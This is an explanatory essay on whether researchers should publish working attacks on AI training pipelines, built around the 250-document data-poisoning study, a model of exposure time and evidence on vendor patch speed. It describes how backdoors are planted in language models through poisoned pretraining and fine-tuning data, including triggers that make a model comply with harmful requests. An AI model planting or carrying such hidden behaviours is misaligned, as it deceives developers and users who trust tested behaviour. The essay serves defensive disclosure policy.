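# When researchers should withhold working attacks on model training pipelines

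## Attacks on model training and the ways to publish them

A training attack covertly installs a behaviour in an AI model while its developer is still building it. The attacker tampers with something that goes into the model, most often the text it learns from, and the developer may not notice the unintended behaviour in the finished model. Researchers study these attacks to learn how vulnerable current models are, and usually they have to carry one out to do so. They then have working code and must decide whether to publish it or only describe what it does. People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced the same choice for decades.

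*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need to slip into a language model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour. About 250 were enough for every model size tested. The researchers worked at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

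### How developers train a model, and where someone could interfere

A large language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished model: data collection and filtering, the training code, the successive rounds of training, and the files that pass between them.

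To train a language model, developers or suppliers such as Common Crawl first run programs that copy huge numbers of public web pages. Other programs extract the readable text and discard duplicates, pages in the wrong language and pages of poor quality. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, a training program adjusts the model's weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the remaining text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

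The model learns those habits through fine-tuning. Developers first train the base model on example conversations that show the answers they want. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. All training after pretraining is called post-training. The developer then offers the finished model as an online service or publishes its weights, and other companies often fine-tune it again for their own purposes.

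Different actors often handle a model's data collection, training, deployment and application development, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Someone could interfere at each handover.

Web data is the most exposed, because an outsider needs no access to the developer. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that almost anyone can put text online that may end up in a training set. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so the content at an address can change after the compilers have checked it. Fine-tuning data is smaller and more carefully chosen, but it often comes from outside contractors or large pools of paid raters, and one of them could be malicious. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers know less about how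 practical it is to poison this data.

Vassilev and colleagues count control of a learning algorithm's source code among the capabilities an attacker may have. An employee with permission to edit the code is the obvious candidate, but an outsider could gain control through third-party software, since AI development relies on outside components as much as other software does. An attacker can also publish a model that already has the unwanted behaviour and wait for others to download it and build on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such behaviours survived both the next user's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

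### Poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger might be an odd phrase in a user's message to a language model, or a small white square in a picture given to an image classifier. Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

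Data poisoning and backdoors can each occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Poisoned data can shift a model's behaviour for every user, without a trigger. For example, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) made small models favour one of two rival companies. Somebody who controls the training code or the weights may be able to install a backdoor without changing the data.

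Attacks on training also differ from attacks on a finished model. The best known attack on a finished model is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send messages to the model and doesn't change its weights. The developer can respond by screening messages or training the model to resist that kind of prompt. A training attack happens once, before release, and changes the weights, so it affects every copy of the model. An attacker could combine the two by poisoning training data so that a secret phrase later works as a jailbreak on any request. A user who openly fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove its refusals also changes the weights, but this is not a training attack in the sense used here because the user deceives nobody.

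### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers usually expressed how much data an attacker must control as a percentage of the training data. In experiments from 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent. Bigger models train on more text, so by that measure they should be harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the average length in the 2025 study. Souly and colleagues tested whether a percentage was the right measure.

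They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. Because model size and data volume normally rise together, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text to separate the two effects. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

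The behaviour the team installed was harmless. The model was to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. Anthropic gives two reasons for this choice in its account of the work. The goal is clear and easy to measure, and researchers can check for it directly in a pretrained model. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further fine-tuning. To score each model, the team had it continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable each successive token is. A rise of 50 in perplexity already means visibly broken text.

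In models of all four sizes, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

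Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The team then tested attacks on the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In some of these tests, the model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

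Most retellings of the headline number omit its limits. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the post-training a commercial model goes through. Their evidence suggests it might not, since a modest amount of corrective fine-tuning, in a simplified version of that stage, almost eliminated the German-switching backdoor in Pythia. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they had not installed theirs during pretraining. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a commercial model, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails.

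The design also assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training data, which is a large assumption for an outsider. Graf and colleagues simulated one way of placing text on other people's web pages and followed it through crawling, text extraction and filtering. They estimated that about 0.13 per cent of attempts would end up in the final dataset. The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach the dataset, so an attacker using that route would have to make several hundred attempts for each one. Graf and colleagues still considered this feasible with automation. The 2025 result also does not settle what clean data does in every setting. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning where adding clean examples strengthened a backdoor.

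The study removed one reason for thinking large models are safe, that they train on so much data, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial system.

### Terms from software security

The vocabulary for publishing attacks comes from ordinary software. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines a vulnerability roughly as a flaw that lets an attacker do things a system would not normally allow. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, is the oldest organisation that mediates between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. NIST's definitions, which CERT/CC also quotes, include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. This broader scope matters for AI because a developer who trains on unvetted web text has a weak procedure rather than a faulty line of code.

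An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. One that a researcher writes to demonstrate the flaw is usually called a proof of concept. A "working attack" is code, with any data it needs, that carries out an attack when someone runs it. The term covers exploits, proofs of concept, and their counterpart in model training.

The vendor is whoever maintains the affected product. In software, this is normally the company or project behind the program. In AI, it may be a model developer, a dataset maintainer, or a site that hosts models for download. A patch is the vendor's correction. It protects only those who install it, so the CERT guide treats the "deployer" who applies it as a separate role, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Analysts use "time to exploit" to mean the interval between a patch's release and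 the first observed attack, which is negative when the attack came first.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal case. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, who confirms it and says when a patch will be ready. The finder agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch before then. Both sides draft public notices, show them to each other, and release them together. The process often goes less smoothly. Some finders publish alone if a vendor stops replying, though CERT/CC advises them to send the vendor a draft first. Governments now back the practice. In July 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined American, Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity bodies in issuing guidance for suppliers on how to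 run a disclosure programme (NSA, 2026).

### What researchers can release, and the decisions involved

"Publishing an attack" can mean releasing any of several things, and authors can release one without the others.

| Component | What it contains | The 250-document study |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | That the attack works, on which models and how well | Public |
| Description | The method in words, with the experimental design | Public, in detail |
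| Code | Programs that prepare the data, train the model or measure the result | Not public |
| Poisoned data | The altered training examples themselves | Not public |
| Trained weights | A finished model that contains the behaviour | No mention in the ethics statement |

The code published with a paper may analyze an attack or carry it out. Graf and colleagues published their analysis code, which estimates how much planted text reaches a training set. Authors can also choose gated access, a middle course between release and refusal in which they give code, data or weights only to applicants they have approved.

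Withholding here means publishing the finding and a description of the method but not the working attack. Souly and colleagues did this. They judged that a public warning would help defenders more than attackers, and said they would not release code or data that could make such attacks easier.

Researchers who find a weakness have three separate decisions to make: whether to notify anyone who could repair it before the public hears of it, when to publish (at once, on a fixed date, or after a repair), and whether to include a working attack. Discussions of disclosure tend to treat these decisions as one, and each of the standard labels covers several of them. "Full disclosure", as CERT/CC describes it, combines little or no warning to the vendor with immediate publication of everything, including the proof of concept. "Responsible disclosure" gives the vendor a deadline but doesn't specify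 how much is published afterwards. Coordinated disclosure sets the date by negotiation and typically leaves out the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to exploit the flaw.

A researcher who warns the vendor, waits for the patch and then publishes the full exploit has not withheld the working attack. A researcher who warns nobody and immediately publishes a description without code has withheld it, though many people would consider the first researcher more responsible.

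The 2025 study shows that in AI, the decisions about whom to tell, when to publish and what to leave out can be largely separate. One model developer, Anthropic, knew of the result before publication because its staff had helped produce it. But the weakness lay in the common practice of training on public text, so the researchers could not have timed publication to a single vendor's patch. They could still choose what to leave out. The effect of that choice depends largely on the rebuild time, which is how long someone needs to produce a working attack from the published description alone, and the repair time, which runs from publication until an effective fix or defence is in use.

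## The conditions under which withholding code reduces harm

Souly and colleagues withheld their code because they thought it could make attacks easier. Other researchers also publish their findings but withhold some of their materials. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how posts on public websites can influence the sources that AI search engines cite. The researchers published their measurements because companies already sold this kind of manipulation and defenders needed to know how serious it was. They withheld their templates for generating content and other tools that would make misuse easier.

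### The argument in four premises

Withholding a working attack reduces harm only if four things are true. The second sentence of each item gives the strongest objection.

1. Code lets attackers start sooner, or lets more people attack. Capable attackers may already have an attack of their own, in which case the code adds nothing.
2. The published description does not soon give attackers the same ability. A skilled reader, particularly one with an AI model that writes code, may be able to rebuild the attack in days.
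3. Withholding costs defenders less time than it costs attackers. Defenders need working attacks too, because they have to test whether their fixes work.
4. Somebody can repair the weakness, or delay is valuable in itself. If nobody can repair it, withholding only postpones the harm.

Most of these objections are at least twenty years old. Granick (2005), in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, described code as both speech and tool. Computer scientists use it to express ideas exactly, but anyone who has it can also run it, whereas an explanation of how to synthesise the polio virus doesn't supply the laboratory. This is the best reason for treating code differently from other published science, but Granick, a lawyer then at Stanford, did not think it justified restrictions. Attackers can write their own code from a research paper, or work out the flaw from a vendor's patch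 once it is issued. Defenders also use attack code to test patches, adjust firewalls and write intrusion detection rules.

Steven Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security, disagreed. Granick reports that he thought exploit code would probably put far more people at risk than would use it to protect themselves. The disagreement was largely about the sizes of these two groups, which are hard to count.

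AI has weakened the second premise, at least for software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) says the time to turn a patch into a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. A patch is an unusually good starting point because it shows exactly which lines the vendor changed. A paper about a training attack may leave more to work out, so the figure doesn't directly apply there.

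Landolt and colleagues also explain why defenders tend to be slower. Defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Their explanation gives some support to the third premise. Attack code helps defenders write and test a fix, but it doesn't get users to install it. If installation takes up most of the repair time, defenders lose relatively little when researchers withhold the code.

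### A model of exposure

A simple formula makes it easier to compare these delays:

harm = n × h × max(0, F − A)

The number of attackers is n, and h is the harm each of them does per day. A is the number of days from publication until a working attack is in use, and F is the number of days from publication until the fix. F − A is the exposure, the number of days when attackers have a working attack and defenders have no fix. If the fix comes first, F − A is negative and the formula sets the harm to zero.

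Suppose first that the same people would attack whether or not the researchers release the code. Then n and h don't affect the choice, and only the exposure matters. All the numbers below are invented.

Withholding code reduces harm when it delays attackers more than defenders. Suppose that if researchers release the code, attackers are using it by day 10 and defenders have a fix in place by day 90, so systems are exposed for 80 days. If the researchers withhold it, attackers have to rebuild the attack and start on day 40, while defenders have to build their own test attack and finish on day 100. Withholding delays attackers by 30 days and defenders by only 10, which shortens the exposure to 60 days.

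Now suppose attackers can rebuild the attack quickly enough to start on day 12. Withholding the code delays them by only two days but still delays defenders by ten. The exposure rises to 88 days, so releasing the code would have done less harm. The break-even point in this example is day 20. If attackers would start earlier than that without the code, withholding it does more harm than releasing it.

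| Invented case | Exposure if released | Exposure if withheld | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rebuild | 90 − 10 = 80 days | 100 − 40 = 60 days | 20 days less |
| Fast rebuild | 90 − 10 = 80 days | 100 − 12 = 88 days | 8 days more |
| No repair within a year | 365 − 10 = 355 days | 365 − 40 = 325 days | 30 days less |
| Code given to defenders only | 90 − 10 = 80 days | 90 − 40 = 50 days | 30 days less |

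If nobody would repair the weakness within a year even with the code, defenders lose nothing when it is withheld. But withholding it delays attackers by only 30 days, about 8 per cent of the exposure. The delay helps more when a repair is close. If defenders needed 30 days with the code and 40 without it, withholding it would cut the exposure from 20 days to none. Even a short delay could matter if it protected a company until a particular date, such as the end of a training run that the attack would have spoiled.

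The last row of the table represents perfect gated access, where only defenders get the code. Landolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about releasing AI models that are good at finding software flaws. In their model, defenders do best when they get the new AI model before everyone else. They took their estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models, so their result is better evidence for the reasoning behind early access than for the size of its benefit.

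Granick doubted that anyone could keep such a group closed. Every business would want to join, there is no principled way to choose among them, and some members will leak. A leak would let attackers start earlier, closer to day 10, while defenders outside the group were still waiting.

### When code brings in more attackers

The calculation changes a great deal if releasing the code increases the number of attackers. Suppose that in the fast-rebuild case, where withholding did harm, ten people are skilled enough to rebuild the attack, and releasing the code would add another 40 who could run it but not write it. Release then produces 50 attackers for 80 days each, or 4,000 attacker-days. Withholding produces ten attackers for 88 days each, or 880 attacker-days.

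Each of the 40 newcomers would probably do less damage than one of the ten skilled attackers. But release would be the better choice only if a newcomer did less than one-fortieth of the damage a skilled attacker does. In this example, almost all the benefit of withholding comes from keeping unskilled people out.

It also depends on the skilled attackers not sharing their work. If one of them rebuilds the attack by day 12 and posts it online, all 50 have it for 88 days, and withholding has made things worse again. The researchers therefore need to know how soon someone willing to share the attack could rebuild it. The average attacker may take much longer, but that makes little difference.

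The assumption of 40 newcomers may be too high for some training attacks. Code that prepares poisoned documents does not put them into a developer's dataset, and the simulation by Graf and colleagues suggests that this step is laborious for an outsider. An attacker with code for tampering with a model does not face this obstacle, because they can upload the tampered model for others to download.

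Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a more elaborate model that separates skilled and unskilled attackers. The paper is about releasing AI model weights, but the question of who can manage without them is much the same for attack code. Commey replaces fixed start dates with probabilities. A group without access may still build, steal or buy a substitute. If it does so at a constant rate of λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

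In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits for a substitute of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50 per cent. Immediate release would raise both to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders, so restriction holds back the defenders more in this example.

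That result can reverse when attackers are unskilled. Their chance of finding a substitute may be close to zero, so release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Commey's rates are illustrative, and each of the four release policies in the study is best under some set of assumptions. Researchers can use the model to identify the quantities they would have to estimate, but not to decide whether to withhold code.

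### Why the norms of software security may not suit AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research does more to help misuse or to prevent it. They argued that the answer depends on several facts about a field, and that AI researchers had adopted conclusions from software security without checking whether those facts were the same in AI.

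Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge independently or can't use it. It benefits defenders only if an adequate defence exists and they can understand the research and deploy that defence. In software, disclosure often helps defence more than attack, because a vendor can usually write a patch and distribute it to everyone who uses the product. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that nobody can assume this for AI.

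The misuses they had in mind included synthetic video that impersonates people, facial recognition aimed at vulnerable groups, and drones that disrupt air traffic. Someone who deceives a viewer with a fake video exploits the viewer's trust in what they see, which no company can patch.

In the exposure model's terms, Shevlane and Dafoe questioned whether F is short enough for publication to help defenders much. If it isn't, openness loses its main benefit and the case for withholding is stronger. How much withholding achieves then depends on how long the delay lasts. If a weakness remains for years, a thirty-day delay achieves very little, while a ten-year delay would achieve a lot.

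*Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (Kaufman, 2023) compares how the two fields handle disclosure. Kaufman had worked in biosecurity for about a year and had picked up some computer security as a software engineer. Computer security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they broke into systems. Kaufman thinks this has been tremendously positive, because companies can fix their products, programmers learn to avoid the same mistake, and users have fairly easy ways to protect themselves. A weakness in human biology, by contrast, has no vendor to fix it. A specific fix can take years, and a general one may not exist. Kaufman concludes that biologists concerned about deliberate misuse are right to be more secretive.

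After a training attack, the developer can filter the data or retrain the poisoned model. But no single patch protects every model that learns from public text, and people who have already downloaded a poisoned model may never replace it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think AI developers should learn from the software security community's long experience that systems become safer when outsiders can examine them. They point out that hiding an attack leaves the underlying flaw for others to discover. They cite the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

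This conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe less than it might seem to. Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers about what their systems should withstand. It doesn't follow that everyone should have a working attack on a system that falls short. Hall and colleagues favour staged disclosure and say that their approach does not require publishing every detail. They also concede that AI makes it harder to decide whom to warn. If a model has memorised private records, for instance, researchers might need to notify its developer, the owner of the data or the people the records describe, and their interests may conflict.

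In a forum discussion of Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, one reader suspected that published frameworks for analysing risk lead people to tick boxes and cover themselves instead of thinking about a new threat. The person who posted the paper replied that this framework was loose enough to prompt thought, and that even box-ticking may be better than barely thinking about large risks. The exposure model is more likely to encourage box-ticking than Shevlane and Dafoe's list, because a formula with numbers in it looks more certain than it is.

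### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody has the attack on the day of publication, which researchers can seldom be sure of. Granick notes that attackers who find a flaw have every reason to keep quiet about it, since a report would lead the vendor to fix it. Independent discovery can also be very fast. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a Linux flaw that a second researcher reported nine hours after the first. Kaufman attributes this to the growing number of groups that use AI to search software for flaws, and warns that secrecy can make a problem seem less urgent while limiting who may work on it.

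The first worked example can be extended to include attackers who already have the attack. They can use it for 90 days if the researchers release their code and for 100 days if they withhold it, because defenders take longer without the code. For other attackers, the figures are still 80 and 60 days. If all attackers do equal harm per day, withholding reduces total harm only if fewer than two-thirds of them already have the attack.

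Economists have reached a similar conclusion about disclosing flaws, as distinct from code. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann concludes that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when unknown flaws are easy for attackers to find. If they are hard to find, attackers learn something from the announcement that they would not otherwise have learned.

The formula also treats the repair time as fixed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats it as dependent on the disclosure policy, because a vendor who expects publication may work faster. If a public exploit adds to the pressure on the vendor, withholding it could delay the repair by more than the ten days in the example.

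Deterrence could reduce the number of attackers, since some people won't attempt an attack if they expect defenders to catch them. Defenders who have studied working code may be better at spotting its use. But the threat of punishment has often been weak. In figures Granick cites, US federal prosecutors declined 64 per cent of the computer fraud cases referred to them in the 1998 fiscal year. Prosecuting someone for poisoning training data would be even harder if they had posted the data anonymously, months before anyone trained a model on it.

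Withholding also makes research harder to check. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of how well AI systems write exploits, gives readers anonymised outcomes and enough material to reproduce the overall statistics. It leaves out the exploit instructions, the patches and the full records of what the AI systems did, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits others' ability to repeat the experiment. If such a study is wrong, defenders may spend months on a threat that is smaller than reported or neglect one that is larger.

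*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers partial solutions. It points to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects, and it proposes a scale of disclosure levels for AI research. At one level, researchers announce at once that they are withholding material and explain why, then release it later. That would let other people check the result eventually, though perhaps after developers had acted on it.

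Trust is the hardest of these omissions to quantify. Hall and colleagues argue that people who can neither avoid a technology nor judge it for themselves need to know that independent experts can examine it. In their example, critics had long doubted that removing names from datasets protected anyone's privacy, but organisations took the doubts seriously only after researchers identified individuals in data that companies such as AOL and Netflix had published. Researchers can give a convincing demonstration without releasing their code publicly, but outsiders then have to rely on the researchers' word or on the few people allowed to see the code.

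## Does disclosure make software vendors fix flaws sooner?

Withholding code could delay fixes if public attacks pressure vendors to work faster. Most of the evidence about that pressure concerns the publication of flaws, with or without code.

### The main study of patch speed

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured how much faster vendors release patches once a flaw is public. It combined records from CERT/CC, which normally told vendors about a flaw before publishing it, with records from SecurityFocus, a website where people often posted flaws without waiting for a patch.

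They used survival analysis, a method best known from medical studies of how long patients live, to study how long vendors take to release a patch. The method can include flaws that vendors still hadn't patched when the data ended. Those flaws have no patch date, but researchers know the vendor took at least until then. Leaving them out would make vendors look faster than they were.

Arora and colleagues found that disclosure multiplied the hazard rate for patches by nearly two and a half. This rate, estimated by survival analysis, is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so. Suppose a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw is secret. It has a 26 per cent chance of releasing the patch within 30 days and takes 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.37 per cent, those figures become 51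 per cent and 42 days.

An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), reported that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch. That is 2.37 times the original rate, so it is almost certainly the same estimate worded differently. It describes how quickly vendors patched and does not mean that they eventually patched more than twice as many flaws. The 2006 version also reported that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

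Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source vendors, and both dealt with severe flaws sooner. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC was not involved. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that its analysis of each flaw was useful to them. If so, vendors were faster partly because CERT/CC helped them in private.

### Whether publication caused the difference

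Finders choose which flaws to publish, so public and secret flaws may differ in ways that affect how quickly they are patched. Some finders publish because the vendor has ignored them, which would make disclosed flaws look slow to patch. Others may publish flaws that are simple to understand and so quick to fix, which would have the opposite effect. Survival analysis can adjust for recorded differences, such as severity, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a vendor's attitude.

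The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) shows how much the answer depends on adjusting for severity and other factors. It reanalyses data that Arora and colleagues had released from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. The data cover 2001 to 2003, so this was not a direct rerun of the main estimate. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately disclosed ones. The blogger suspected that finders tend to report dangerous flaws privately and that vendors deal with those first. After the adjustments, the blogger concluded that vendors took 35 per cent longer when disclosure was private, or 63 per cent longer in a revised model.

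The 35 per cent figure appears to be backwards. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means a higher hazard rate and so a quicker patch. The coefficients for severity and open-source vendors are positive, as expected from the original study, but the main coefficient for private disclosure is positive too. At average severity, the printed numbers imply that vendors patched private flaws at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. The model also explained little of the variation in patch times, and an effect that changes direction within three years is weak evidence for either side.

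Arora and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they designed their study around this question and got consistent results from a second public dataset. But their data are more than twenty years old, from a time when automatic updates were less common and many vendors had no regular process for handling reports from outsiders.

*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors also patched faster under pressure from legislation. They patched flaws that exposed or corrupted data sooner than flaws that mainly made a system unavailable.

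People who report flaws for a living tend to think publicity makes vendors fix them sooner. *Uncoordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Childs, 2024) describes a dispute between Microsoft and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme at the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. In May 2024 the programme told Microsoft that attackers were already using a Windows flaw. Microsoft patched it in July without telling the programme or crediting it. Childs has a grievance, but he is also a former Microsoft employee with years of experience of how vendors behave. He thinks they typically move fast on flaws that are already public, and that this tempts frustrated researchers to publish everything at once.

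### How a deadline can work without publication

A researcher may be able to pressure a vendor by credibly promising to publish a flaw on a fixed date, without having to publish it before it is patched. Arora, Telang and Xu's 2008 model explains why.

In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC promises to keep a flaw secret for a "protected period", and the vendor chooses when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, while waiting longer harms its customers. The vendor bears only part of that harm, so if left alone it will typically patch later than would be best for everyone. When the protected period ends, many more attackers learn of the flaw, and each further day of delay does much more harm.

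A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it for themselves and cost customers 1 unit of harm per day. After publication the figure is 9 units. The vendor bears a quarter of its customers' losses, and a patch released on day t costs it 3,600/t units to produce. It therefore chooses t to minimise

3,600/t + ¼ × (customers' losses up to day t)

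| Deadline | Patch released | Customers' losses | Cost of patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 20 | Day 40 | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Immediate publication | Day 40 | 360 | 90 | 450 |

With a 60-day deadline, the vendor patches on the last day. Before the deadline, taking one more day saves the vendor about 1 unit and costs it only 0.25 units in customers' losses. After the deadline, one more day would cost it 2.25 units. The patch arrives 60 days earlier than it would without a deadline, and nobody publishes an unpatched flaw.

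Immediate publication produces an even faster patch, but it exposes customers to every attacker for all 40 days. This vendor will also miss any deadline shorter than 40 days. A fast patch is therefore not enough to show that a disclosure policy is good, so Arora and colleagues' 29-day figure is limited evidence about harm.

Arora, Telang and Xu also considered customers who can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, for instance by switching off the affected feature. Their ability to do so gives the public body more leverage and allows a shorter protected period, but customers who can't protect themselves may be worse off. In the model, a vendor can always fix flaws faster by spending more, which may not be true of a volunteer who maintains open-source software in their spare time.

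### What happened when researchers set deadlines

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, publishes figures on how vendors respond to its deadlines. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws.

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. If it did not, the team published the details on day 90. A vendor that was nearly ready could ask for a 14-day extension. When attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had only seven days.

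The team's overall figures run to July 2025. It has since listed individual flaws in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and, for flaws reported in 2026, in its *Reporting Transparency*. The last two rows below are counts from those lists.

| Flaws reported | Number | Patched within 90 days | Patched within 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 84.5% | 96.9% |
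| June to December 2025 | 38 | 63% | 87% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% | 87% |

Project Zero gets 96.9 per cent by counting patches released during the grace period as on time. The recent figures are lower, but they come from few flaws and a different mix of products. The 2026 row includes only flaws whose 90 days had run out by 3 November. Six of these remained unpatched, one of them only two days past its deadline. The other five were in Android or Pixel phones, which are products of Google, the company that runs Project Zero.

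The same list shows why survival analysis is useful. Among the 57 flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had already fixed, the median time to a fix was 42 days. But this figure leaves out the six overdue flaws and 44 still within their deadline, and it gives too much weight to recent flaws with quick fixes. Among the 46 flaws whose deadline had passed, the median was about 70 days.

These figures also don't show when users received the fixes. For 46 of the 57 fixed flaws, Project Zero says the date when the first user's device was protected is unknown.

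The contrast with the years before deadlines is large, but vendors also built security teams and learned to ship updates more often. It is better to compare the same vendor over time. Project Zero reports that one company responded 40 per cent faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its updates in response to the policy. The team does not name either company, and it presumably chose favourable examples.

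Some of the gain may also come from delaying fixes for other flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. If a vendor moves engineers from one urgent flaw to another, the deadline changes which flaw is fixed first without making customers much safer.

Project Zero has also tried applying pressure earlier. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without releasing technical details or code at that point. The main aim was to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, which often take months to pass on a fix. The trial had no comparison group, so the lower figures for late 2025 don't show that it failed.

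### Shorter deadlines for flaws found by AI

In November 2026, Project Zero decided that 90 days was too long to give vendors to fix a flaw before publishing it. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have the same tools, so they are more likely to find a flaw before the vendor fixes it. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

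The new policy cuts the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It also ends the grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch. The team will publish on the deadline whether or not a patch exists, with few exceptions. Vendors that patch sooner will therefore give their users more time to install the patch before the details come out. Under the old rules, users had 30 days whether the vendor patched on day 10 or day 83. With a fixed 90-day deadline, they have 80 days in the first case and seven in the second.

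Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a similar change, reducing the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. The company says different models increasingly find the same flaws, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still normally wait 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details.

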